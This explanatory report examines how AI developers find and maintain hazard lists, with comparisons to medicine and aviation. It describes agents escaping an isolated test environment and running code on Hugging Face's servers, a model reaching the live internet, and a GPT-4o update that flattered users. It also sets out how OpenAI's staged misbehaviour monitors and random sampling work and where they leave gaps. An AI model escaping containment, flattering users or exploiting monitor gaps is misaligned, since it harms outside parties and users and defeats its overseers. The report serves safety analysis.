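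They also found no structured hazard log. DeepMind had described three threats (sabotage of code, research and decisions) in narrative form, without a traceable record of their causes, consequences and severity. If staff later saw the model do something suspicious, they would have no obvious entry to update and no link to the claims that the behaviour weakened.

The published case also included no defined process for keeping it valid. The reviewers would expect such a process to include triggers for re-evaluation, such as a model update, a jump in measured ability, wider deployment or new intelligence about threats. These triggers need a clear system boundary, but the case did not specify whether "the model" included scaffolds and tools, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. Without that boundary, nobody can tell whether giving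 the model a new tool or giving another department access requires a review.

One of the premises may have been wrong from the start. DeepMind's researchers assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and concluded that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. In July 2024, however, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and no stealth was involved. An indicator that tracks changes since release would not have exposed the error in this premise, because nothing had changed.

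These findings concern only what DeepMind published. The company may have had a private hazard log or private review triggers, and the reviewers could not tell whether it had used the case to decide on a release or meant it as research. They had also set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach better suited to finding faults than to reaching a balanced verdict. They praise the case as unusually explicit and regard its gaps as typical of the field.

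Even a perfect safety case would have a timing problem. This review took three months, so if it had begun on the day DeepMind published, only about one month of the stated validity period would have remained when it ended.

### Many claims and many versions

Lee and colleagues give several reasons why safety cases are hard to maintain for AI at scale. Unlike aircraft software, which stays fixed after certification, AI systems keep changing through retraining, new data and new tools. Each change can invalidate existing evidence, so developers have to renew claims and evidence across versions. Many companies also build products on another company's model, which may change without their knowledge, and they can't keep the version they assessed.

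To handle updates, Lee and colleagues suggest comparing each version with the one before, keeping indicators within limits set in advance, and recording which version each result belongs to. Developers should also compare new versions with a fixed baseline, because a series of declines, each too small to be statistically significant, can add up to a serious one.

The worked example does not test this part of the approach, because it makes a single comparison with no update to the model. It concerns an AI system that helps officials score bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8 percent when one was an AI and 3.0 percent when both were human.

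False alarms also limit the use of indicators. Leveson's team listed 250 risks in the management of the Shuttle programme. If a developer had 250 indicators and checked each one weekly, with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm per check, its staff would have to investigate about 130 false alarms a year. Ratiu and colleagues propose that if an indicator goes off again before anyone has finished analysing the last alarm, the team should consider itself overloaded and take precautions immediately. A better solution is to need fewer indicators. Most of the 250 Shuttle risks required no continual monitoring because shaping and hedging actions could deal with them.

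### Assumptions nobody wrote down

The main objection to all these methods is that indicators cover only the assumptions somebody thought to record. A new capability is dangerous largely because nobody expected it. Ratiu and colleagues raise this objection to their own approach. They accept that perhaps no set of indicators can detect every way a safety case fails for a complex system in an open world.

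They reply that the indicators should be monitored as well. The set of indicators is incomplete if a loss occurs while every lower-level indicator is within its limit, or if an indicator near the top of the argument crosses its limit when none of those below it has.

The script that emptied a table in the live database shows how this could work. The scaffold had held every delete command for approval, and the approver had read each one, so the indicators for those assumptions gave no warning. But a nightly check of the change log against the approvals would detect hazard H1 itself. Since no lower-level indicator had given a warning, an analyst would know to look for an unwritten assumption, in this case that data changes only through delete and overwrite commands. Leveson would then have the analyst find out why the team left it out, because the team may have missed others for the same reason.

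Engineers can also protect against a hazard without knowing all its causes, as Leveson points out. A nightly backup limits the damage from a deleted table whether the cause is a script, a careless approver or something nobody has thought of.

This reply is convincing for hazards that people can observe and recover from, although it still lacks testing, since Ratiu and colleagues had not yet validated their monitors when they proposed them. It is much weaker when the first occurrence would be a catastrophe, or when the developer would never see it. For example, a database log would show no mismatch if someone used the model's advice to build a weapon. For hazards like these, developers have to find the missing assumption before it fails. Outside reviewers can help, as Barrett and colleagues did when they challenged the premise about human oversight.

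## Have AI developers revised their lists when new hazards appeared?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before release and why none of them stopped the launch.

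### The flattering update

| Check before release | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus sensitive topics such as suicide and health | No test tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by the company's experts | How the model comes across in use | Some testers felt that something was slightly off, but nobody identified it as sycophancy |
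| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The company's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test to show whether a new version complied. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process. A simple check that every written constraint had a test would probably have helped more here than a better method for finding hazards.

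The user trial also had a weakness, because it partly measured what the training had just rewarded. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI also uses those ratings to judge its user trials. A model that had learned to please users could therefore score well even if its answers had got worse. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Testing the changes one at a time did not expose the problem either, because each had looked beneficial on its own.

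OpenAI launched the update on the strength of good metrics, despite the unease of a few expert testers, and later called that decision wrong. The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see from user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and was complete about five days after the rollout began.

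On 2 May, OpenAI said it was building sycophancy tests into its release process. It also promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when the user trial looks good. This could help catch unlisted hazards, since a tester's unease may be the only early sign of one, but only if managers are willing to delay a popular product because a tester is uneasy.

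OpenAI took longer to add emotional reliance to its list. In its May account, it mentioned over-reliance as a possible harm and admitted that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. OpenAI had not updated its tests to reflect this change. Its standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and in October it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the tests for future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the results to 27 October, six months after the flattering update.

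Part of the delay is understandable because someone first had to define a bad answer. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts and reported that a model update on 3 October reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. For the new test sets, OpenAI used language models to judge whether an answer broke its policies. OpenAI did this measurement itself, and it covers only the model's answers. It can show whether the model encourages dependence, but it can hardly show whether a person is becoming dependent over months of use.

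### The Hugging Face incident

Hacking, by contrast, was already on OpenAI's list of dangerous capabilities when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. During a test of their hacking ability, the agents left the environment that was supposed to isolate them. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that they then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. This is a real case of H3 in the code assistant's analysis, unwanted connections to outsiders' computers, except that the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

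The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

OpenAI did not publish a list of the assumptions behind its tests, but three are fairly clear from how it ran the tests and what it changed afterwards.

| Assumption | What happened in July 2026 | What OpenAI changed |
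|---|---|---|
| The test environment keeps agents away from the internet | Agents reached the internet and then Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has strong models keep testing the barriers |
| The model is not capable enough for these tests to need monitoring | OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misbehaviour | OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models |
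| Serious risk begins when customers get the model | A model without customers caused the harm | A model must pass a safety review before each new stage of use |

The assumption about monitoring depended on an estimate of ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had left the monitoring off because it underestimated what the model could do. The old Codex analysis had the same weakness, since a low estimate of ability made a severe hazard look improbable.

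OpenAI's written policy partly reflects the assumption about customers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarises the rules. A model with High capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, needs adequate safeguards before deployment. Only a model with Critical capability, which could open entirely new routes, also needs them during development. This distinction makes sense if the main danger is that customers will misuse the model, but it offers less protection when the model can do damage during a test.

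OpenAI first paused research-cluster work in which advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company then restored a more restricted way to run code and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting for their environments to meet the new standard. For two weeks, OpenAI had also stopped training intended for its next products. These measures interrupted both research and product training, which suggests the company took the failure seriously.

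However, one incident does not explain all of these changes. On 7 August, OpenAI had concluded that Astra, a different model, might have reached Critical capability in hacking. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI says the changes were part of a wider tightening of standards as its models improved.

### Does the new monitoring work?

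OpenAI described the expanded monitoring on 29 October. It works in stages, with the cheapest check first:

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, even if this produces false alarms.
2. A second model reads the recent conversation, including the agent's reasoning and its use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case from the full record and can run code in an isolated environment.
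4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the record with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI is still assessing whether the classifiers can detect new kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5 percent of the activity they do not flag to the second-stage model. If the classifiers miss a new kind of misbehaviour completely, a single instance has a 5 percent chance of reaching that model. With 45 instances, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 90 percent (1 − 0.95^45), if OpenAI samples them independently. Random sampling is therefore much better at finding repeated misbehaviour than a single disastrous act, though the second-stage model must still recognise the problem.

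OpenAI tested its new monitors by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their environment. That would have given staff more than 30 hours to stop the agents before they breached Hugging Face's systems.

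The replay is useful but fairly weak evidence. As Diario TI points out, OpenAI ran it itself and nobody has published an independent check. The company also expanded the system after the incident, when it already knew what had gone wrong, and a known attack is easier to detect than a new one. The replay did not show how quickly staff would have acted on the alert, or whether agents would have behaved the same way under the new monitoring.

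A real event in September is better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. But the assumption that the environment was isolated had failed, as it had in July. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October, to strengthen its safeguards.

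Detection helps only if someone can stop the model in time. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. A model could therefore keep running for about an hour even if everyone met the targets. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service OpenAI introduced in November that can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it. Nearly all the remaining delay therefore comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

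OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as Astra, and most of the work of models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. This coverage still depends on OpenAI judging how capable a model is, which it got wrong before July. A low threshold leaves room for some error, but a rule based on what a model can access, such as monitoring every model that has tools, would depend less on that judgement.

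### Staged reviews and the missing rewrite

OpenAI partly applies such a rule, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). It monitors its advanced models in all internal deployments that use tools. It also divides a model's life into research in isolated environments, practical use by OpenAI's employees, and release to outside users, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, the company relies more on the model's behavior and on controls in the product.

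The reviews before internal use are the most important change for hazard analysis, because a model can cause a loss well before release. They give staff a fixed point at which to reopen the analysis before more people can use the model. They are less useful when a released model gains a new ability through a customer's scaffold, because there is no later stage to trigger a review. OpenAI then has to rely on monitoring and outside reports.

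It is also unclear how independent the reviews are. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. A firm rule would specify which decisions these bodies must see.

OpenAI has moved quickly on safety cases. In late September, it called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be hard, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By the second week of November, it required every research job involving agents to be linked to an approved safety case. A requirement introduced this fast may allow fairly light documents, but someone now has to write down why a job is safe before it starts, and later reviewers can check that reasoning.

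OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous capabilities, but it had apparently not published the new version by early December. The latest public text appears to be version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. The company still applied the existing framework on 1 September, when it declared Astra its first model with Critical hacking ability in *Path to Astra*. At the end of September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. In late November, an essay by OpenAI's leaders proposed common capability thresholds for the whole industry, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports, but the proposal did not replace the company's own rules.

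OpenAI has therefore changed its practice faster than its policy. That is the better order in an emergency, since a new document would not have stopped the agents. But outsiders still have no current list of the capabilities OpenAI tracks and the safeguards each level requires. The old framework was also incomplete at the Critical level, which Astra has now reached. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of version 2, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities, so the company had to work out much of that response when it already had such a model.

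There is also some doubt about who maintains the list. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If responsibility did move between teams that month, OpenAI would have needed to hand over every open item explicitly, because a hazard log is of little use when nobody knows who is responsible for an entry.

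### What developers have added and removed

The frameworks have changed in other ways since 2025. The table includes changes to what developers promise to do about hazards, as well as changes to which hazards they cover, because listing a hazard offers little protection if the developer no longer has to act on it.

| Date | Document | Change | Developer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Added five research categories: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. Removed persuasion | To concentrate on risks that meet five criteria, and to handle persuasion through other policies |
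| September 2025 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 | Added harmful manipulation | To put into practice its research on how generative AI can manipulate people |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | Added safety roadmaps and risk reports. Removed the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate | A developer that paused alone would leave the pace to less careful competitors |
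| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Added a separate public document and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation | To show how its practices match new legal requirements in California and the EU |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Announced a rewrite | Models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023 |

Under its 2025 revision, OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These criteria keep the list short enough to act on, but they also exclude some serious hazards. A harm that builds up slowly, such as emotional reliance, would probably not qualify, and neither would one that nobody yet knows how to measure.

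The research categories partly address this problem. They cover dangers that do not yet meet the criteria for tracking, and OpenAI committed to developing threat models and tests for them. Two of these categories, "undermining safeguards" and "long-range autonomy", come close to describing what the agents did in July 2026, fifteen months after OpenAI listed them. OpenAI had therefore foreseen the general kind of danger, but research categories did not carry the thresholds and required safeguards of tracked ones.

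OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and now addresses it through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A hazard can be managed well this way, but it no longer has a capability threshold in the framework that obliges the company to add safeguards. The flattering version of GPT-4o appeared nine days after this change, and it broke a Model Spec rule that OpenAI did not test for before release. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

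Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own. The two categories are not identical, since Google DeepMind's covers models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Still, the two developers reached opposite conclusions in the same year about whether much the same danger belonged in their frameworks. A shared method for deciding which hazards to list would have made this disagreement easier to examine, though it might not have resolved it.

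Anthropic's revision kept the hazards largely the same but changed how the company would respond to them. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes the response to a hazard depend on market position, which has nothing to do with whether the model is safe. There is a serious argument that a lone pause achieves little, because the danger from other developers' models would continue. But an aircraft maker could not justify flying with a known fault by pointing out that its rivals were flying too.

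OpenAI loosened its rules in a similar way in 2025. The company had previously said it would release no model above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). Under the revised framework, it can release a model with High capability if the safeguards are good enough. It may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change does not meaningfully increase the danger. Some experts praised the clearer categories and the attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were worried.

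Outsiders can follow such changes only if developers record them properly. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi warns readers not to use the framework's appendix as a list of changes, because it is incomplete. Engineers would consider this a basic fault in a hazard log, which should record the date, reason and approver for each removal.

### How the frameworks score

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published an assessment showing that these weaknesses are common. They scored each of 12 companies on 65 criteria. For each score, they recorded the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so that others could check the result.

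Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. For identifying risks, the median was 16 percent, and a company that combined the best existing practices would score 47 percent.

The scores for finding unknown kinds of risk, both before and after release, were among the lowest, and the frameworks contain little about how a new category would be added to the list. A customer who discovers a new danger can report it, but it is hard to tell from these documents who must assess the report and by when.

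Responsibility was also poorly defined. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had become weaker over time without clear justification. They point out that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat without a record of what changed and why.

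Stelling and colleagues scored companies mainly on whether they had made a written commitment, not on its quality. The criteria come from a risk management proposal by Campos and others, and Campos is also one of the assessors, so companies with a different approach may reasonably dispute the criteria. The scores also predate the 2026 revisions, including Anthropic's, so they are not a current ranking.

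OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o suggests that a developer's practice can be better than its written framework. The company recognised a new hazard after release and eventually adopted a standard test for it, though outside its framework. But both of OpenAI's revisions followed a public failure, and neither case shows a routine for collecting new hazards and adding them to the list. OpenAI now accepts that a fixed set of tests covers only known risks. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина reports in *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) that in December 2026 the company described combining such tests with monitoring and with AI agents that deliberately search for misbehaviour. What these agents find depends on their access and resources, and it does not show how often a problem occurs in real use.

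### Lists kept by outsiders

Developers can also check their own lists for missing hazards by comparing them with lists that other people maintain. The AI Risk Repository, kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), opened in August 2024 with 777 entries from 43 earlier classifications and had more than 1,600 entries by spring 2025. Many entries overlap, so the number of distinct hazards grew more slowly. The repository is useful for finding large gaps in a list, but its editors collect risks from published work, so a new danger appears only after someone has written about it.

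OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, keeps a much shorter list of the ten most important risks in applications built on language models. It published the first edition in August 2023 and a major revision in November 2024, then added a separate list for agents in December 2025. The main list went more than a year between major revisions, which is slow compared with the pace of new models but quick enough for general types of weakness. The first edition already included "excessive agency", which means a model has more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires. This entry would have given the company with the code assistant a good reason to ask at release what customers might connect the model to.

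Neither MIT nor OWASP can make a developer act on a new entry. A customer's contract can require a supplier to follow OWASP's list, and a security team may adopt it as good practice. Otherwise, a developer can read a new edition and decide that it does not apply without recording why.

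## How do medicine and aviation handle hazards found late?

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, asks a company to add a newly found serious risk to a drug's label, the company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain in writing why the label should not change. Makers of aircraft and medical devices also have duties that continue after the sale. The table lists the main arrangements in the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aircraft.

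| Product | Who watches for new hazards | Who must report | Who can order a change | How users hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The company and the FDA | The company | The FDA | A new label and public warnings |
| Medical devices | The manufacturer, hospitals and the FDA | Manufacturers and hospitals, after deaths and serious injuries | The FDA | Notices to customers, recalls and software updates |
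| Aircraft | The manufacturer, airlines, the FAA and accident investigators | Manufacturers and airlines, for specified faults | The FAA | Orders to owners and operators |

### Medicines: years to find, months to correct

Drug trials are too small to reveal every side effect. Most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge's *Postmarket safety events common*. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 people has only about a 10 percent chance of including a case. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 will be affected.

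In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and FDA public safety communications. There were 123 such events, which affected 71 of the drugs, or 32 percent. Only three were withdrawals. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

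Events were 2.2 times as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early signs of benefit. This may be because less evidence before release leaves more to discover afterwards, though these drugs also treat different illnesses. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs had a safety action after approval, at a median of 2.2 years. Most of those actions were additions to the label's ordinary warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count, so this figure does not show that approvals have become riskier since their earlier study.

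The FDA keeps checking drugs for hazards after it approves them. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that 97 of the 110 drugs approved from 2009 to 2012 came with at least one postmarketing requirement, usually a further study that the company has to carry out. Companies also send in safety reports, generally every quarter for the first three years and every year after that. The FDA can also find problems through its own monitoring systems, such as Sentinel (RAPS, *New FDA Guidance Explains Process*), so it does not depend entirely on what companies choose to tell it.

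Congress gave the FDA the power to require label changes in 2007, as FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2013) explains. A draft revision, FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), sets out the process:

1. The FDA sends the company a letter with the new information and proposed wording. If several companies' products share the risk, it aims to write to all of them on the same day.
2. Within 30 days, the company submits a revised label or a written rebuttal.
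3. If they disagree, the two sides have up to 30 days for discussion, which the FDA can extend.
4. If they still disagree, the FDA can order the change within another 15 days.
5. The company then has 15 days to submit the new label, or 5 days to appeal.

Without an extension or an appeal, even a company that resists at every step must submit the new label about 90 days after the first letter. Fines are capped at $1 million for all violations in one proceeding, which a large company could easily pay. A company in violation also may no longer lawfully ship the drug across state lines, which is a stronger threat. The FDA expects to issue orders to change a label rarely.

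Ninety days is short compared with 4.2 years, so most of the delay in medicine seems to come from finding and confirming the hazard. An AI regulator that copied only the power to order changes would not address that slower step.

Two details of the process would be useful for AI models. "New safety information" can come from a new analysis of existing data, so a company can't object that the facts were already available. Under a similar rule, a retest that reveals a capability the first testers missed would count as new information. The duty to update a label also continues after a company stops selling the drug, until the FDA formally withdraws its approval. Old AI models can likewise remain in use after their developers have turned to newer ones.

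### Devices that change according to a plan

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to keep looking for hazards after production begins. They must collect information from users, from the people who install and maintain the device, from suppliers and from public sources. They then check whether a previously unrecognised hazard has appeared, whether a known risk has become unacceptable, and whether the state of the art has changed. If so, they reopen the risk management file, the device industry's fuller version of a hazard log. They must also consider what to do about devices already in use, so correcting the next model may not be enough. Regulators in the United States and Europe recognise the standard as a way of meeting their requirements, though it is not a law.

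Devices that contain AI raise a further problem because their makers expect to retrain them. If every new version needed a fresh application, a manufacturer might leave a known weakness in place to avoid the paperwork. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that the manufacturer submits the plan with its original application, and the FDA authorises the planned changes along with the device. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

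Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan: a description of the changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new application. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance also covers when a change still requires a new application.

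Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays of adults. Its plan allows retraining on images from more hospitals. Before releasing a new version, the company must test it on 400 X-rays of collapsed lungs that are kept out of training. The lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the share the new version finds must be at least 90 percent. A similar test limits false alarms.

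| Proposed change | Result | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on images from ten more hospitals | Finds 376 of 400, or 94%, with a lower limit of about 91%, and passes the false-alarm test | Release it under the plan and record the change |
| Retrain again the following year | Finds 368 of 400, or 92%, with a lower limit of about 89% | Keep the existing version, because the new one fails the agreed test |
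| Offer the software for children | The plan covers only adults | Apply to the FDA again, however well the software performs |

The second version may well be good enough, since it found 92 percent of the cases. But the company agreed to the limit before it had a new version to sell, so it can't lower the limit now. Leveson recommended deciding on responses beforehand for the same reason.

A change control plan covers only changes that the manufacturer makes. If doctors started using the software on children without telling the manufacturer, it would have to find out through the monitoring that ISO 14971 requires. The code assistant's maker was in the same position when customers built their scaffold.

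### A directive that was too weak

In aviation, continuing airworthiness is the work that keeps an aircraft safe throughout its service life. If the FAA finds a dangerous condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair the aircraft or to change how crews operate it. Nobody may fly an aircraft that does not comply. The FAA knows whom to contact because aircraft are registered.

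The Boeing 737 MAX had flight software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a mistaken activation at once, so it classified the hazard as "major", the second-lowest of four levels. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation board, the NTSB, describes how Boeing checked this in a simulator. The tests moved the aircraft's horizontal tail as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause it, so pilots never faced the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off at the same time.

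Boeing had a warning in 2012 that the assumption was doubtful. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, compared with about four seconds in FAA guidance, and called the outcome catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found no evidence that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA. The report, by the committee's Democratic majority, is harsh in tone but relies heavily on Boeing's and the FAA's own documents.

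Part of the hazard analysis was also out of date before the aircraft carried any passengers. Boeing changed MCAS during flight testing, but its hazard table still described the earlier limits on what the software could do, and Boeing did not repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures. Boeing concluded in December 2018 that this broke no rules, and the FAA reached the same conclusion in early 2019. If they were right, the rules allowed a manufacturer to certify a changed design without fully updating its hazard analysis.

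On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA sent owners and operators an emergency directive. It told crews to use an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser (uncontrolled movement of the horizontal tail), which includes switching off the electric motor that moves it. The directive did not mention MCAS. The FAA had removed the name from a draft because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency.

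On 3 December, FAA staff estimated that if MCAS remained unchanged, a fleet growing to 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over about 30 years, even with the directive in force. They assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix expected by July 2019.

The short-term risk could have looked small, according to a rough calculation that is not the FAA's. If 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 years of service. A fleet of 387, the number in service by March 2019, would accumulate about 226 years of service in the seven months before the expected correction. At the same rate, about 0.02 crashes would be expected in that period.

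But the result depends heavily on the one-in-100 figure. By December, two Lion Air crews were known to have faced the fault, on consecutive flights of the same aircraft, and one had crashed. Two flights are far too few to establish a failure rate, and the directive should have improved the odds for later crews. Still, if half of all crews failed, the same calculation would give about 1.2 crashes before the correction arrived.

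On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same kind of sensor fault, killing all 157 people on board. Flight data suggest that the crew switched off the motor, as the directive instructed. But the aircraft was already badly out of balance, and they had to keep pulling back hard on the controls to stay level. The motor appears to have been on again later, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

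The FAA grounded the aircraft after this second crash. According to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019), the FAA said it had used the December estimate to validate its decision to issue the directive. PBS's *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix* reports that Stephen Dickson, who headed the FAA by the time Congress questioned the agency, conceded that the decision "did not achieve the result that it needed to achieve". An expert panel later recommended 13 improvements to the estimation method. The FAA declined to discuss the 2018 assessment with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

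The FAA had the authority, the addresses and a numerical forecast, and it acted within nine days. Its directive was too weak because it still relied on pilots to recognise the fault and respond in time, which the first crash had called into question. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, also criticised the directive for not requiring training on MCAS, and noted that the cockpit signs differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser.

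The maker of the code assistant could easily repeat this mistake. If an authorised person approved a destructive command by habit, the company might send customers a reminder to read each command carefully. It would have updated its analysis and notified its users, but safety would still depend on people paying attention, which they had just failed to do. Blocking such commands on live data would be a stronger interim measure.

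The 737 MAX also shows a weakness in duties to report. When a manufacturer decides which faults are serious enough to report, the regulator may never learn of those the manufacturer misjudges. In August 2017, Boeing discovered that a cockpit alert meant to warn crews when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 percent of the aircraft. An internal review concluded that this did not affect safety, and Boeing postponed the fix until 2020 without telling the FAA or the airlines. Both Boeing and the FAA later said the alert was not critical for safety, though Boeing acknowledged it would help crews understand a sensor failure.

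### Which of this could work for a general-purpose model?

Aviation and medicine's methods for handling hazards found late depend on conditions that AI models only partly meet. In the table, a hosted model is one that customers can use only through the developer's servers.

| Condition | Aircraft | Medicine | Hosted model | Model with published parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed design | Yes, apart from approved changes | Yes, but doctors find new uses | Each version's parameters are fixed, but prompts, tools and scaffolds are not | No, anyone can fine-tune a copy |
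| Known users | Yes, through registers | Doctors and pharmacies know the patients | The developer knows its account holders, but often not their customers | No |
| Recall | The regulator can ground the fleet | Pharmacies can stop selling it, but patients may keep some | Yes, often within a day or so | No |
| An authority with its own data | Yes, including flight recorders after a crash | Yes, including Sentinel | Mostly no, because the developer holds the usage records | No, since there may be no central record |

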